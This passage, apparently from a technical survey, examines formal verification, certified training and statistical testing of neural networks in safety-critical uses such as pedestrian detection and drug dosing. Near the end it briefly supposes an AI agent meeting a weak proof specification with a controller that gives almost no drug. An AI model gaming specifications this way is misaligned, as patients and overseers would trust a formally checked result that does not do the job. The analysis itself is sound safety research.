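Murray also offers a repaired certifier, which requires m > L·ε + E, where E is a proven limit on the effect of rounding across all the allowed images. Murray checked the underlying theory with the proof assistant Rocq, using AI tools to develop the proof, but the certifier is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified. The repair lowers certified accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.17% for digits. For small colour photographs, certified accuracy falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% if engineers first measure the rounding error with a high-precision run. With 16-bit numbers, the certifier proves nothing, which is a serious limit because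 many specialised chips use 16 bits or fewer for speed.

### Errors in verifiers

A verifier is a large program, and an ordinary bug can also make its results wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the main track of the 2026 verification competition. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. The other five tools had none. Agate was an early prototype, and a last-minute bug, since fixed, had corrupted its counterexamples.

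Some of these entries are counterexamples that a tool failed to supply properly, not false proofs. The counts may also miss false proofs, because the organisers may not notice one unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, reported 204 "proofs" and had only two errors of any kind on its record, although its developer describes its proofs as unsound because the tool estimates the range of outputs from samples.

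The organisers also changed how they judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions let counterexamples break the stated limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove the original property while another "refuted" a relaxed version, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the limits, and the organisers computed the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks. If that output missed the forbidden region by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still earned full points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. Using one fixed version of the software makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but another machine might still reach a different verdict.

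Benchmarks with known answers can expose false proofs that no rival tool would refute. For one benchmark, the designer took 100 logical formulas, exactly half of which were known to be satisfiable, and translated them into networks much as in the earlier 3SAT example. Another, SoundnessBench, includes some tasks with hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods have trouble finding. A verifier that reports a proof for a task with a known counterexample has a bug, but passing these benchmarks does not show that a verifier is free of bugs.

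### Proofs that another program can check

A stronger remedy is to make the verifier output a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. The small network that illustrated splitting into cases, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with inputs between 0 and 1, shows how this works. To prove that its output y never exceeds 2.2, the verifier looks for a contradiction in each state of the second unit:

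- If the unit is active, y = 2x₁. A violation would need 2x₁ > 2.2, but doubling the input limit x₁ ≤ 1 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2.
- If the unit is inactive, y = x₁ + x₂. A violation would need x₁ + x₂ > 2.2, but adding the limits x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

The certificate consists of the split and the limits' multipliers, which are 2 in the active case and 1 and 1 in the inactive case. Finding suitable multipliers can be hard, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing them as exact fractions, so that rounding cannot affect the check.

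A checker can have the same faults as a verifier. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the verifier Marabou came with a checker that itself used floating-point numbers. Researchers later rewrote the checker in Imandra, a language that let them compute exactly and prove the checker correct, though the new version ran more slowly. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the result as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, and says that directly verifying a mature verifier would be nearly infeasible. AI agents have since made very long software proofs much easier to produce, so that judgement may be out of date, but a small checker is still easier to verify. In *PICID* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues describe a verifier that writes its proofs in an existing standard format for an independent checker, and they report valid proofs in the vast majority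 of cases.

The main obstacle is the size of the proofs, because every case needs its own multipliers. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tries to shorten finished proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) instead divides the work into a proof about a simplified network and a proof that it covers everything the original can do. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require certificates from every competitor.

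With a certificate, engineers no longer have to trust the verifier, but they still have to trust that the network in the certificate behaves like the one in the car, because the multipliers above rely on exact arithmetic.

### Verifying what actually runs

In fixed-point arithmetic, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Each number is stored as a whole number of equal steps, such as 1/256, and whole numbers have the same sum in any order as long as no total outgrows its storage. With 32-bit integers, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is always 1. Multiplication still needs rounding, but by a known, limited amount, so Szász and colleagues see fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practical soundness. Jia and Rinard likewise suggest quantised networks, which use small integers. Quantising can change a network's answers, so engineers must verify the quantised network itself. Cordeiro and colleagues note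 that this requires different methods from those in mainstream verifiers.

Another approach is to translate the network into ordinary code and verify the code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error this can catch. The function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU, always increases with x in exact arithmetic. In single precision, it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 but about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger input, so a proof that the exact function never decreases does not hold for the code.

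The tools for this are still poor. Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks in C, with known answers and networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of tasks, wrong on 3% and inconclusive on the rest. CBMC solved the most, 371, but also gave 121 wrong answers. ESBMC solved 162 with no wrong answers, but its 2026 version solved only 114. Even a perfect tool of this kind would cover only what the C code determines, so users would still have to trust the compiler, the processor and often the mathematical library. It would not help with a network that runs through a graphics processor's own library instead of that code.

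Engineers can also control the environment so that every run uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding. If the verifier follows these exactly, the theorem by Szász and colleagues guarantees that interval bounds hold for the deployed network. The guarantee covers only that configuration, and a software update or a different number of images per run can invalidate it. Some machine-learning libraries let engineers fix the choice of algorithm, but according to Cordeiro and colleagues, ONNX Runtime does not. Murray, whose certifier accounts for rounding, leaves merged operations and hardware-specific routines to future work.

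### Conventional software also depends on assumptions

The seL4 proof is also about a model, which assumes, among other things, that the hardware works. General software verifiers likewise rely on assumptions about memory and external libraries. Manino and colleagues cite two accidents that involved no learned component. Errors in converting numbers between formats destroyed a $370 million rocket and contributed to soldiers' deaths when an air-defence missile failed.

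The gap is wider for most neural networks, mainly because nobody has precisely defined what it means to run one. seL4's developers had a detailed account of what their C code should do, and an automatic tool can now check the compiled program against it on some processors. Convolution is the central operation in most image networks, but the ONNX documentation describes it in a single sentence, with no mathematical definition. A conventional compiler is normally expected to preserve a program's results, whereas the software that runs a network may rearrange its arithmetic for speed, which can change the results.

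Learning does not cause this gap. A hand-written fluid simulation on a graphics processor also has results that depend on the order of addition, while a small trained network that uses integers on a simple chip may avoid the problem entirely. Proofs about ML components do concern an idealised model, but this is a poor basis for claiming a "fundamental impossibility". Engineers already know how to narrow the gap by giving up some speed, accuracy or choice of hardware. Learning does make the gap more dangerous in one respect, because a reviewer can read a suspicious line of code but has little chance of spotting sabotage among millions of weights.

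## Training or restricting components so that they can be verified

Engineers usually train a network for accuracy and only try to verify it afterwards. Networks may therefore be hard to verify because of how people build them now rather than because they learn from data, which is a serious objection to the 2020 claim. Engineers could train a network to be provable or choose a type that makes proof easy, just as the seL4 team could adapt its code to suit the proof.

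### Worst-case bounds in the training loss

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. For a classifier with two classes, the usual loss is

log(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the correct class's lead, meaning its score minus the other class's score. If an image of a pedestrian scores 3.5 for "pedestrian" and 2 for "no pedestrian", the lead is 1.5 and the loss is about 0.20.

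Certified training replaces this lead with the smallest lead that any allowed change to the image could produce. Computing that value exactly would mean solving the verification problem at every training step, so the training program uses a lower bound instead, usually from interval arithmetic. Suppose interval arithmetic puts the "pedestrian" score between 2 and 5 and the other score between 1 and 3. The lower bound on the lead is then 2 − 3 = −1, which gives a loss of 1.31. The training program adjusts the weights to narrow the two ranges or move them apart. Once the first range lies entirely above the second, the same arithmetic proves that the network is robust around that image.

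The main alternative is adversarial training, which searches for a damaging change to each image and trains on the result. Networks trained this way are hard to fool but also hard to verify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Both networks had the same seven-layer design, and each colour value could change by up to 2/255. The adversarially trained network classified 88.67% of unaltered test images correctly and withstood strong attacks on 72.41%. But a leading verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each, so the team recorded the network's certified accuracy as roughly zero. The network with certified training reached a certified accuracy of 65.08%.

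Ten images is a small sample, but a network provable on 65% of images would almost never fail on all ten. Since the two networks had the same size and layout, the difference must come from the training method. This is good evidence for the objection. The tradeoff was a fall in ordinary accuracy to 79.21%.

Interval arithmetic gives looser bounds than straight lines do, yet training with it gives better results. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work: tighter bounds make the loss harder to reduce by small steps, and training with intervals produces networks on which interval bounds are fairly accurate.

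Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of accuracy, so the best current methods combine the two approaches, for example by minimising

(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × interval loss.

This mixture no longer bounds the worst case, but that does not weaken the eventual proof, because a verifier checks the finished network separately. As Melis and colleagues reduced α from 0.05 to 0.0005 in one experiment, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

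### What the 2026 figures mean

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with a mixed loss of this kind as a benchmark for the 2026 verification competition. Before the competition, Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results:

| Images and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
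|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

In the first row, the network classifies 83.54% of unaltered test images correctly (its standard accuracy). For 66.04% of the images, the verifier also proved that changing the colour values by up to two brightness steps cannot make the answer wrong. That leaves 17.5% classified correctly but not certified. Timeouts account for at most 6.58 percentage points of this, so in most of these cases the verifier presumably found a change that produced a wrong answer.

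If the allowed change rises to eight steps, which is still hard for a person to notice, the normal network misclassifies 43% of the unaltered photographs, compared with fewer than 10% for ordinary networks.

The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or about 5%. These queries took about 35 days of computing and neither proved nor disproved the property being checked. Nearly half of them came from the wide network in the second row, whose certified accuracy is almost six points below that of the normal one. The wide network may still be the more robust of the two. If the property held in every query that timed out, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of images and the normal one on 72.6%. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as on the network.

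Published figures in this field are probably a little too high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers commonly choose their training settings using results on the test images. When they chose settings using separate images, results on CIFAR-10 were always worse. They also found that progress on larger changes to the image has stalled. Plain interval training, introduced in 2018, still gives some of the best results at 8/255 when carefully tuned. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, it certifies 35.28% of images at that size, against 35.84% for their new method. At 2/255 the improvement is much larger, from 55.99% to 65.08%.

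On easier tasks, certified training reduces standard accuracy very little. Melis and colleagues certified 93.98% of images of handwritten digits against changes of up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, while standard accuracy fell from 99.43% to 98.85%.

### Networks that are easy to certify by design

Another option is to restrict the network so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz. Certifiers like Murray's need a limit on how fast the winning class's lead can shrink as the input changes. In a 1-Lipschitz network that limit follows from the design, so certifying an image takes little more than running the network once. SortNet, a network of this type, was certified on 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, more than any ReLU network in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. At 2/255 it did worse than most of them.

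The method also works at a much larger scale. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes restricted networks with about a billion weights that certify more ImageNet photographs than earlier networks of this type. One of its tests limits the total change across the image to 1, which is less than one brightness step per colour value when spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies the idea to labelling every pixel, one of the three tasks in the self-driving example.

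Size is therefore no longer a decisive obstacle to proving local robustness, but local robustness falls far short of what engineers want from a pedestrian detector. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, criticises the usual limits on pixel changes as narrow and artificial, because real cameras have to cope with rain, fog and objects that people have altered. Certified training makes a written property easier to prove, but engineers still have to write a property that captures what they want from the detector.

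### A drug-dosing controller with a proof

For some small controllers, people can write such a property. Vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections, can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high and fail to cure the patient if it is too low. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours from five numbers: the drug's concentration in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLU units. Its training data came from 50 simulated patients whose doses followed a simple rule.

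The team proved that, in their model of the body, the drug's concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the network gives. A neural network verifier cannot prove this directly, because the statement covers unlimited time and the concentration follows exponential curves. Sirman and colleagues therefore reduced it to a property of a single dose:

1. In the model, each dose D raises the concentration to a peak and then wears off. The peak is p·D, where p is a constant that depends on how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug and on the patient's blood volume.
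2. Suppose the concentration is c when a dose is due. If c + p·D is no higher than the limit, the new dose cannot push the total over it, because the drug from earlier doses is already declining. This assumes that each dose peaks before the next one.
3. The concentration is therefore still within the limit when the next dose is due, and the argument repeats for every later dose.

For example, if the limit is 20 and the current concentration is 14, the next dose may add at most 6 at its peak. The network only has to satisfy c + p·D ≤ limit for every permitted input. Once p is fixed, this is a linear inequality, which existing verifiers can handle. The team wrote it in Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of networks. Vehicle translated it into queries for the verifier Marabou, which checked the network. Vehicle also translated it for the proof assistant Rocq, where the team proved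 that the inequality implies the result for unlimited time.

Sirman and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. The Rocq proof uses Marabou's output as an assumption, without a certificate that Rocq could check, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the result. They did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, because they aimed only to show that a trained network could meet the specification. A controller that gave almost no drug would also meet it but leave the infection untreated. The model treats the body as a single volume, although more accurate models exist. It also assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals usually give vancomycin by drip for severe infections.

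The theorem has another gap, because its formula for the total concentration adds up only the doses the controller gives. Drug left over from earlier treatment affects the choice of the first dose, but the formula does not include it. This looks easy to repair, but it shows that a computer-checked theorem can still leave out something a doctor would care about.

The method can also be used outside medicine. Sirman and colleagues describe an earlier example, VerSAILLE, which starts from a rule that a proof assistant has shown to be safe for all time and uses that rule to derive a requirement for the network. Its developers applied it to aircraft collision avoidance.

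### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this kind of guarantee to much more powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what counts as acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model. In Vancomycert, the world model is the model of the body, the specification is the concentration limit, and the verifier is Marabou combined with Rocq.

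A natural criticism is that most of the difficulty lies in the world model and the specification. According to *Science of Safe AI*, verification tools often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these typically have no mathematical form. What counts as harm also depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care.

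*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that a world model's predictive accuracy does not establish that it is safe to rely on. Errors in its observations, memory or predictions can lead to unsafe decisions and can persist when the model is updated. A world model for a self-driving car would have to predict what pedestrians will do. If it learned this from data, engineers would have another ML component to verify.

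Supporters have several replies. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the world model to cover only the effects that matter to the specification and, where possible, to overstate rather than understate what could happen. Designers can also use several models, or a probability distribution over models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learning world models in a form that programs can analyse, and cites research that measures the error from simplifying them. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, so designers don't have to define a perfectly safe world.

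These replies are convincing when people understand the physics well. Vancomycert's model ignores that the body eliminates the drug faster at high concentrations, so it overstates the danger and the safety proof still holds. On a street, the same caution would mean a world model that allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, and the car could hardly move. If the model allows less, someone needs evidence about how pedestrians behave, which a proof cannot supply.

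The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has pursued the idea since 2024 in a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally directed. ARIA first planned to demonstrate AI in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only behind such checks. It then cancelled a strand that would have developed specialised machine learning and moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the strand was cancelled because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

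ARIA has also since dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on such checks has become less likely.

ARIA attributes these changes mainly to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of world models. It let the existing projects on physical systems continue, but most of the new work concerns software, where people can already write precise specifications. The programme is therefore unlikely to show soon whether anyone can build a trustworthy world model of a street.

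### Proofs written by AI

In 2026 AI agents wrote very large computer-checked proofs, both in mathematics and for software such as xv6. This should make systems like Vancomycert easier to build. Sirman and colleagues say that finding a suitable network property and proving that it is sufficient takes a lot of time, which limits the method's appeal to industry, but AI agents can probably do much of that work.

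AI may also help find certificates for more complicated controllers. One kind of certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of a system and always decreases as the system moves towards rest. Such a function can be very hard to find but is much easier to check. Ammann proposes training neural networks to act as these certificates, so that AI does the search and a small, trusted program checks the result.

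Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. That is true for the property being proved, but an AI system can still exploit a weak property. An agent asked for a dosing controller and a proof that the concentration stays below the limit could supply the controller that gives almost no drug, and the checker would accept it. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still need to audit carefully.

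Mathematicians usually have a precise statement before they look for a proof. AI could help engineers write one by drafting requirements and finding cases they had forgotten, and ARIA is funding tools for this. Such help would be valuable for a dosing limit or a minimum distance between vehicles, which people can read and judge. It would be much less useful for defining "pedestrian". If an AI system wrote a definition in terms of pixels, nobody could check it by reading it, and a detector proven to match the definition would share any mistakes in it.

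### Which components engineers can make verifiable

Engineers have the best prospects of verifying a component when a few measurable quantities describe its situation and also define harm, as in dosing controllers and collision-avoidance systems. The component need not lose much accuracy, but engineers have to model its surroundings, find a property that the verifier can check, and connect the two with a proof. A cautious model also rules out some safe actions, and the resulting guarantee covers only one kind of harm in one kind of system.

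Engineers can make image classifiers locally robust, but this lowers their accuracy. In experiments by Melis and colleagues on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower with certified training than with adversarial training for perturbations of up to 2/255, and almost 20 points lower for perturbations of up to 8/255. A similar loss could make a pedestrian detector more dangerous, because it would miss more people in ordinary images, while the proofs would cover only tiny changes to the images it gets right.

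The objection is therefore correct about learning in general. Engineers can verify important properties of some learned components, and changing how a component is trained may make a proof possible where it wasn't before. But however they train a detector, they cannot prove that it finds every pedestrian as long as nobody can write down what that means. They can still prove properties of a simpler component placed around the detector, such as one that limits the car's speed, but they have to judge the detector itself by other evidence.

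## Testing and statistical evidence

Engineers who cannot prove that a detector finds pedestrians can still run it on many images and count its mistakes. The number of possible inputs matters less in such testing than how rare a failure the engineers need to rule out. The argument behind the 2020 claim, however, rests on the assumption that testing cannot make up for the missing proof, partly because there are too many possible inputs to try.

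### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a component fails on any given test with probability p. Suppose also that the tests are independent and come from the same mix of inputs that the component will meet in use. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the highest value they cannot reject satisfies

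(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this limit when a series of operations had produced no complications. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

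Ten thousand tests without a failure support the claim that a component fails on at most about 3 in 10,000 inputs, whether it has a million possible inputs or 10¹⁴⁶⁵. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

The assumption of independence is easy to violate. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 10,000 frames in under six minutes. If they all show one street in the same light, they provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent tests. Even if the frames were independent, a test with no failures would still be compatible with about 32 failed frames an hour.

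### One failure in a billion hours

The same formula works for hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers need about 3 billion hours without a failure. One copy of the system would have to run for roughly 342,000 years, and 1,000 copies running side by side would each have to run for about 342 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for civil airliners. They do not think this is excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system that just met the limit would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But the limit did not cover software faults. The committee on aircraft software guidelines had looked for a way to set a number for these too, but concluded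 that no available method gave enough confidence.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), examined ways to shorten testing. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. To have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, at ten inputs a second, the program would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, that would take 23 fixes, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

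Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about 3 inputs in 10¹². But an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions and a million inputs, found many more shared failures than would be expected if failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail on the same input. To show that shared failures are rare enough, engineers would need about as much testing as they would to test the whole system directly.

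Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how far a clean record should change an engineer's mind. If the engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of

t₀/(t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, it has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the next billion. An engineer could start with a better opinion because the developers have a good record, but this does not help much. If ten projects out of ten have succeeded, the same kind of calculation gives the next one a probability of 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that it falls short.

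This limit applies to any system that engineers judge only by running it, whether or not it uses machine learning, because the arithmetic is the same. Both 1993 papers are about conventional software.

The limit also varies between systems. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical ceiling. A reactor's emergency shutdown system, for example, has to act only rarely. Supporting a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per occasion takes about 30,000 failure-free simulated emergencies, which may well be feasible. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

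Faster computers have made long simulated tests easier to run since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the main doubts are then whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether it judges the outputs correctly. A pedestrian detector's outputs are usually judged against labels that people have given the images. If those people overlook the same half-hidden person as the detector, the test counts as a pass.

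Conventional software has the advantage that it may contain no faults at all. If engineers can justify 99% confidence that a program is perfect, it has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however long it runs. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. The seL4 kernel is now a good candidate. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that the failures of learned components are so easy to find that a perfect one seems unlikely in any real application.

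### Miles on the road

Cars need to be less reliable than airliners, and companies can test them on public roads. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. They used the rates for American drivers in 2013 as benchmarks and 95% confidence throughout:

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
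|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as for human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the 3/n formula. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, showing it would take 215 billion miles.

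Fleets have grown much larger since then. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars have covered 270 million miles. At its current rate of more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles and about 53 years to drive 11 billion.

Waymo's 270 million miles do not satisfy Kalra and Paddock's simplest test for deaths, even though they nearly match the distance it requires. The test allows no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. It also assumes that the software stays the same, but Waymo has updated its own over the years. The test's benchmark covers all American roads, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets.

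Road data already provide strong evidence about more common events. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had. The evidence is much weaker for rarer events in a single city. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while human drivers would be expected to have had about 1.2 over the same distance. But drivers no safer than average would also have had none about 30% of the time. By the same reasoning as the 3/n formula, the cars' true rate of such crashes could be as much as 2.5 times the human rate.

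These figures describe whole vehicles, and a vehicle's other parts may compensate for many of its detector's mistakes. The figures are also available only after the cars are on the road. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty about safety to remain when companies released their cars, and a designer still choosing a detector has to decide with far less evidence.

### When the mix of inputs changes

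A detector by itself usually makes errors often enough for engineers to measure its error rate. If it makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 independent images, they know that its error rate on such images is about 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. They often do not know whether the images it processes in use will resemble the test images.

Bensalem and colleagues define the error of a network N as

Σ 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} · Op(x).

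The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The first factor is 1 if the network's answer N(x) differs from the correct answer f(x), and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the probability of meeting x in use, and engineers call these probabilities together the operational profile. The network's error rate therefore depends on the profile.

Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night. If a tenth of the pedestrians in the test appear at night, it misses 0.59% overall. On a route where half the pedestrians appear at night, the same detector misses 2.55%, more than four times the rate in the test. Engineers who know the new proportions can correct for them, but only if their tests included enough pedestrians at night to measure the miss rate there.

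Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a system is trained on and the data it meets in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes several causes. The training data may leave out some of the conditions the system will work in, or may come from a simulator that differs from the real world. Training also tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, which makes the system less accurate overall when the rare cases become common. For instance, a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas.

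The reliability of conventional software also varies with its environment, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers cannot use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. But a learned component may score very well on a test by relying on something irrelevant. The National Academies mention a system that was supposed to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background. Such a system can pass every test that uses photographs from the same collection and then fail on a dog in the snow. Similarly, ResNet-50's ordinary test scores did not indicate how badly it would do on pixelated images.

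Engineers can train another component to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but they then have to test that component too. According to the National Academies, this approach relies on the training data having varied in all the ways that matter, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

### Retraining, similar inputs and coverage

New kinds of vehicle and road layout keep appearing, so the National Academies recommend that engineers continually collect examples of anything new and retrain the system on them. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so the earlier tests were of a different component. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with conventional software, where a repair may introduce a new fault and only a long run without failures can show that it did not. Programmers can often work out which parts of a program a repair affects, but engineers have no comparable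 way to tell which behaviour has stayed the same after retraining.

They can at least rerun their stored tests, which may take only hours. The test images remain a fair sample only if nobody has trained the network on them or chosen the new version for its score on them.

Engineers learn more from a test when they can infer from its result what happens in similar cases. For example, a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Littlewood and Strigini note that software seldom allows this kind of inference, because a small change in the input can make a program follow a different path. Neural networks are no worse in principle, and the scores that a ReLU network computes even change continuously, but they can change so steeply that an invisible alteration to an image produces a different answer. According to the National Academies, researchers had not managed to raise accuracy under deliberate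 attack much above 70% on a well-established benchmark. In ordinary code, a tester can also read the conditions at which behaviour changes and try a value on each side, but a network's weights do not show where those boundaries lie.

Testers of conventional software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements that their tests have run, to find untested code. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, because nearly every image passes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single image can reach almost all of the code.

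Researchers have therefore proposed coverage measures for the network itself, such as the share of units that at least one test has activated. The untidy network that returns roughly the larger of two numbers shows how weak this evidence can be. The input (3, 2) activates all three of its units, so one test gives full coverage. Adding (4, 9) and (1, 0) produces every combination of active and inactive units that occurs for inputs between 0 and 100, excluding the point (0, 0). The network passes all three tests but still violates its specification at (100, 0).

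Bensalem and colleagues find only a weak correlation between such coverage measures and actual defects. They attribute this to individual units lacking the clear meaning that variables in a program have. Coverage can still help testers vary their inputs. Other methods use a generative model to produce realistic test images, so that testers spend less time on failures that would never occur. Neither approach shows that a network is free of faults.

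### Guarantees with a stated confidence

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot provide the provable guarantees that safety-critical systems with learned components need. Their reasons include missing specifications, unpredictable environments and verifiers that cannot handle large networks. The last reason has become less convincing since 2023, because researchers have certified networks with about a billion weights, though only against very small changes to the input. The conclusion is also too sweeping for components such as the vancomycin controller, whose safety limit people can write down, but it still seems right for a pedestrian detector.

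They propose to aim for a statistical guarantee of the form

P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where err is the probability of a wrong answer in use, ε is the highest error probability that engineers will accept, and δ is the risk that the evidence has misled them. The 3/n bound is a simple example. After 10,000 clean and representative tests, engineers can claim an ε of 0.0003 with a δ of 0.05.

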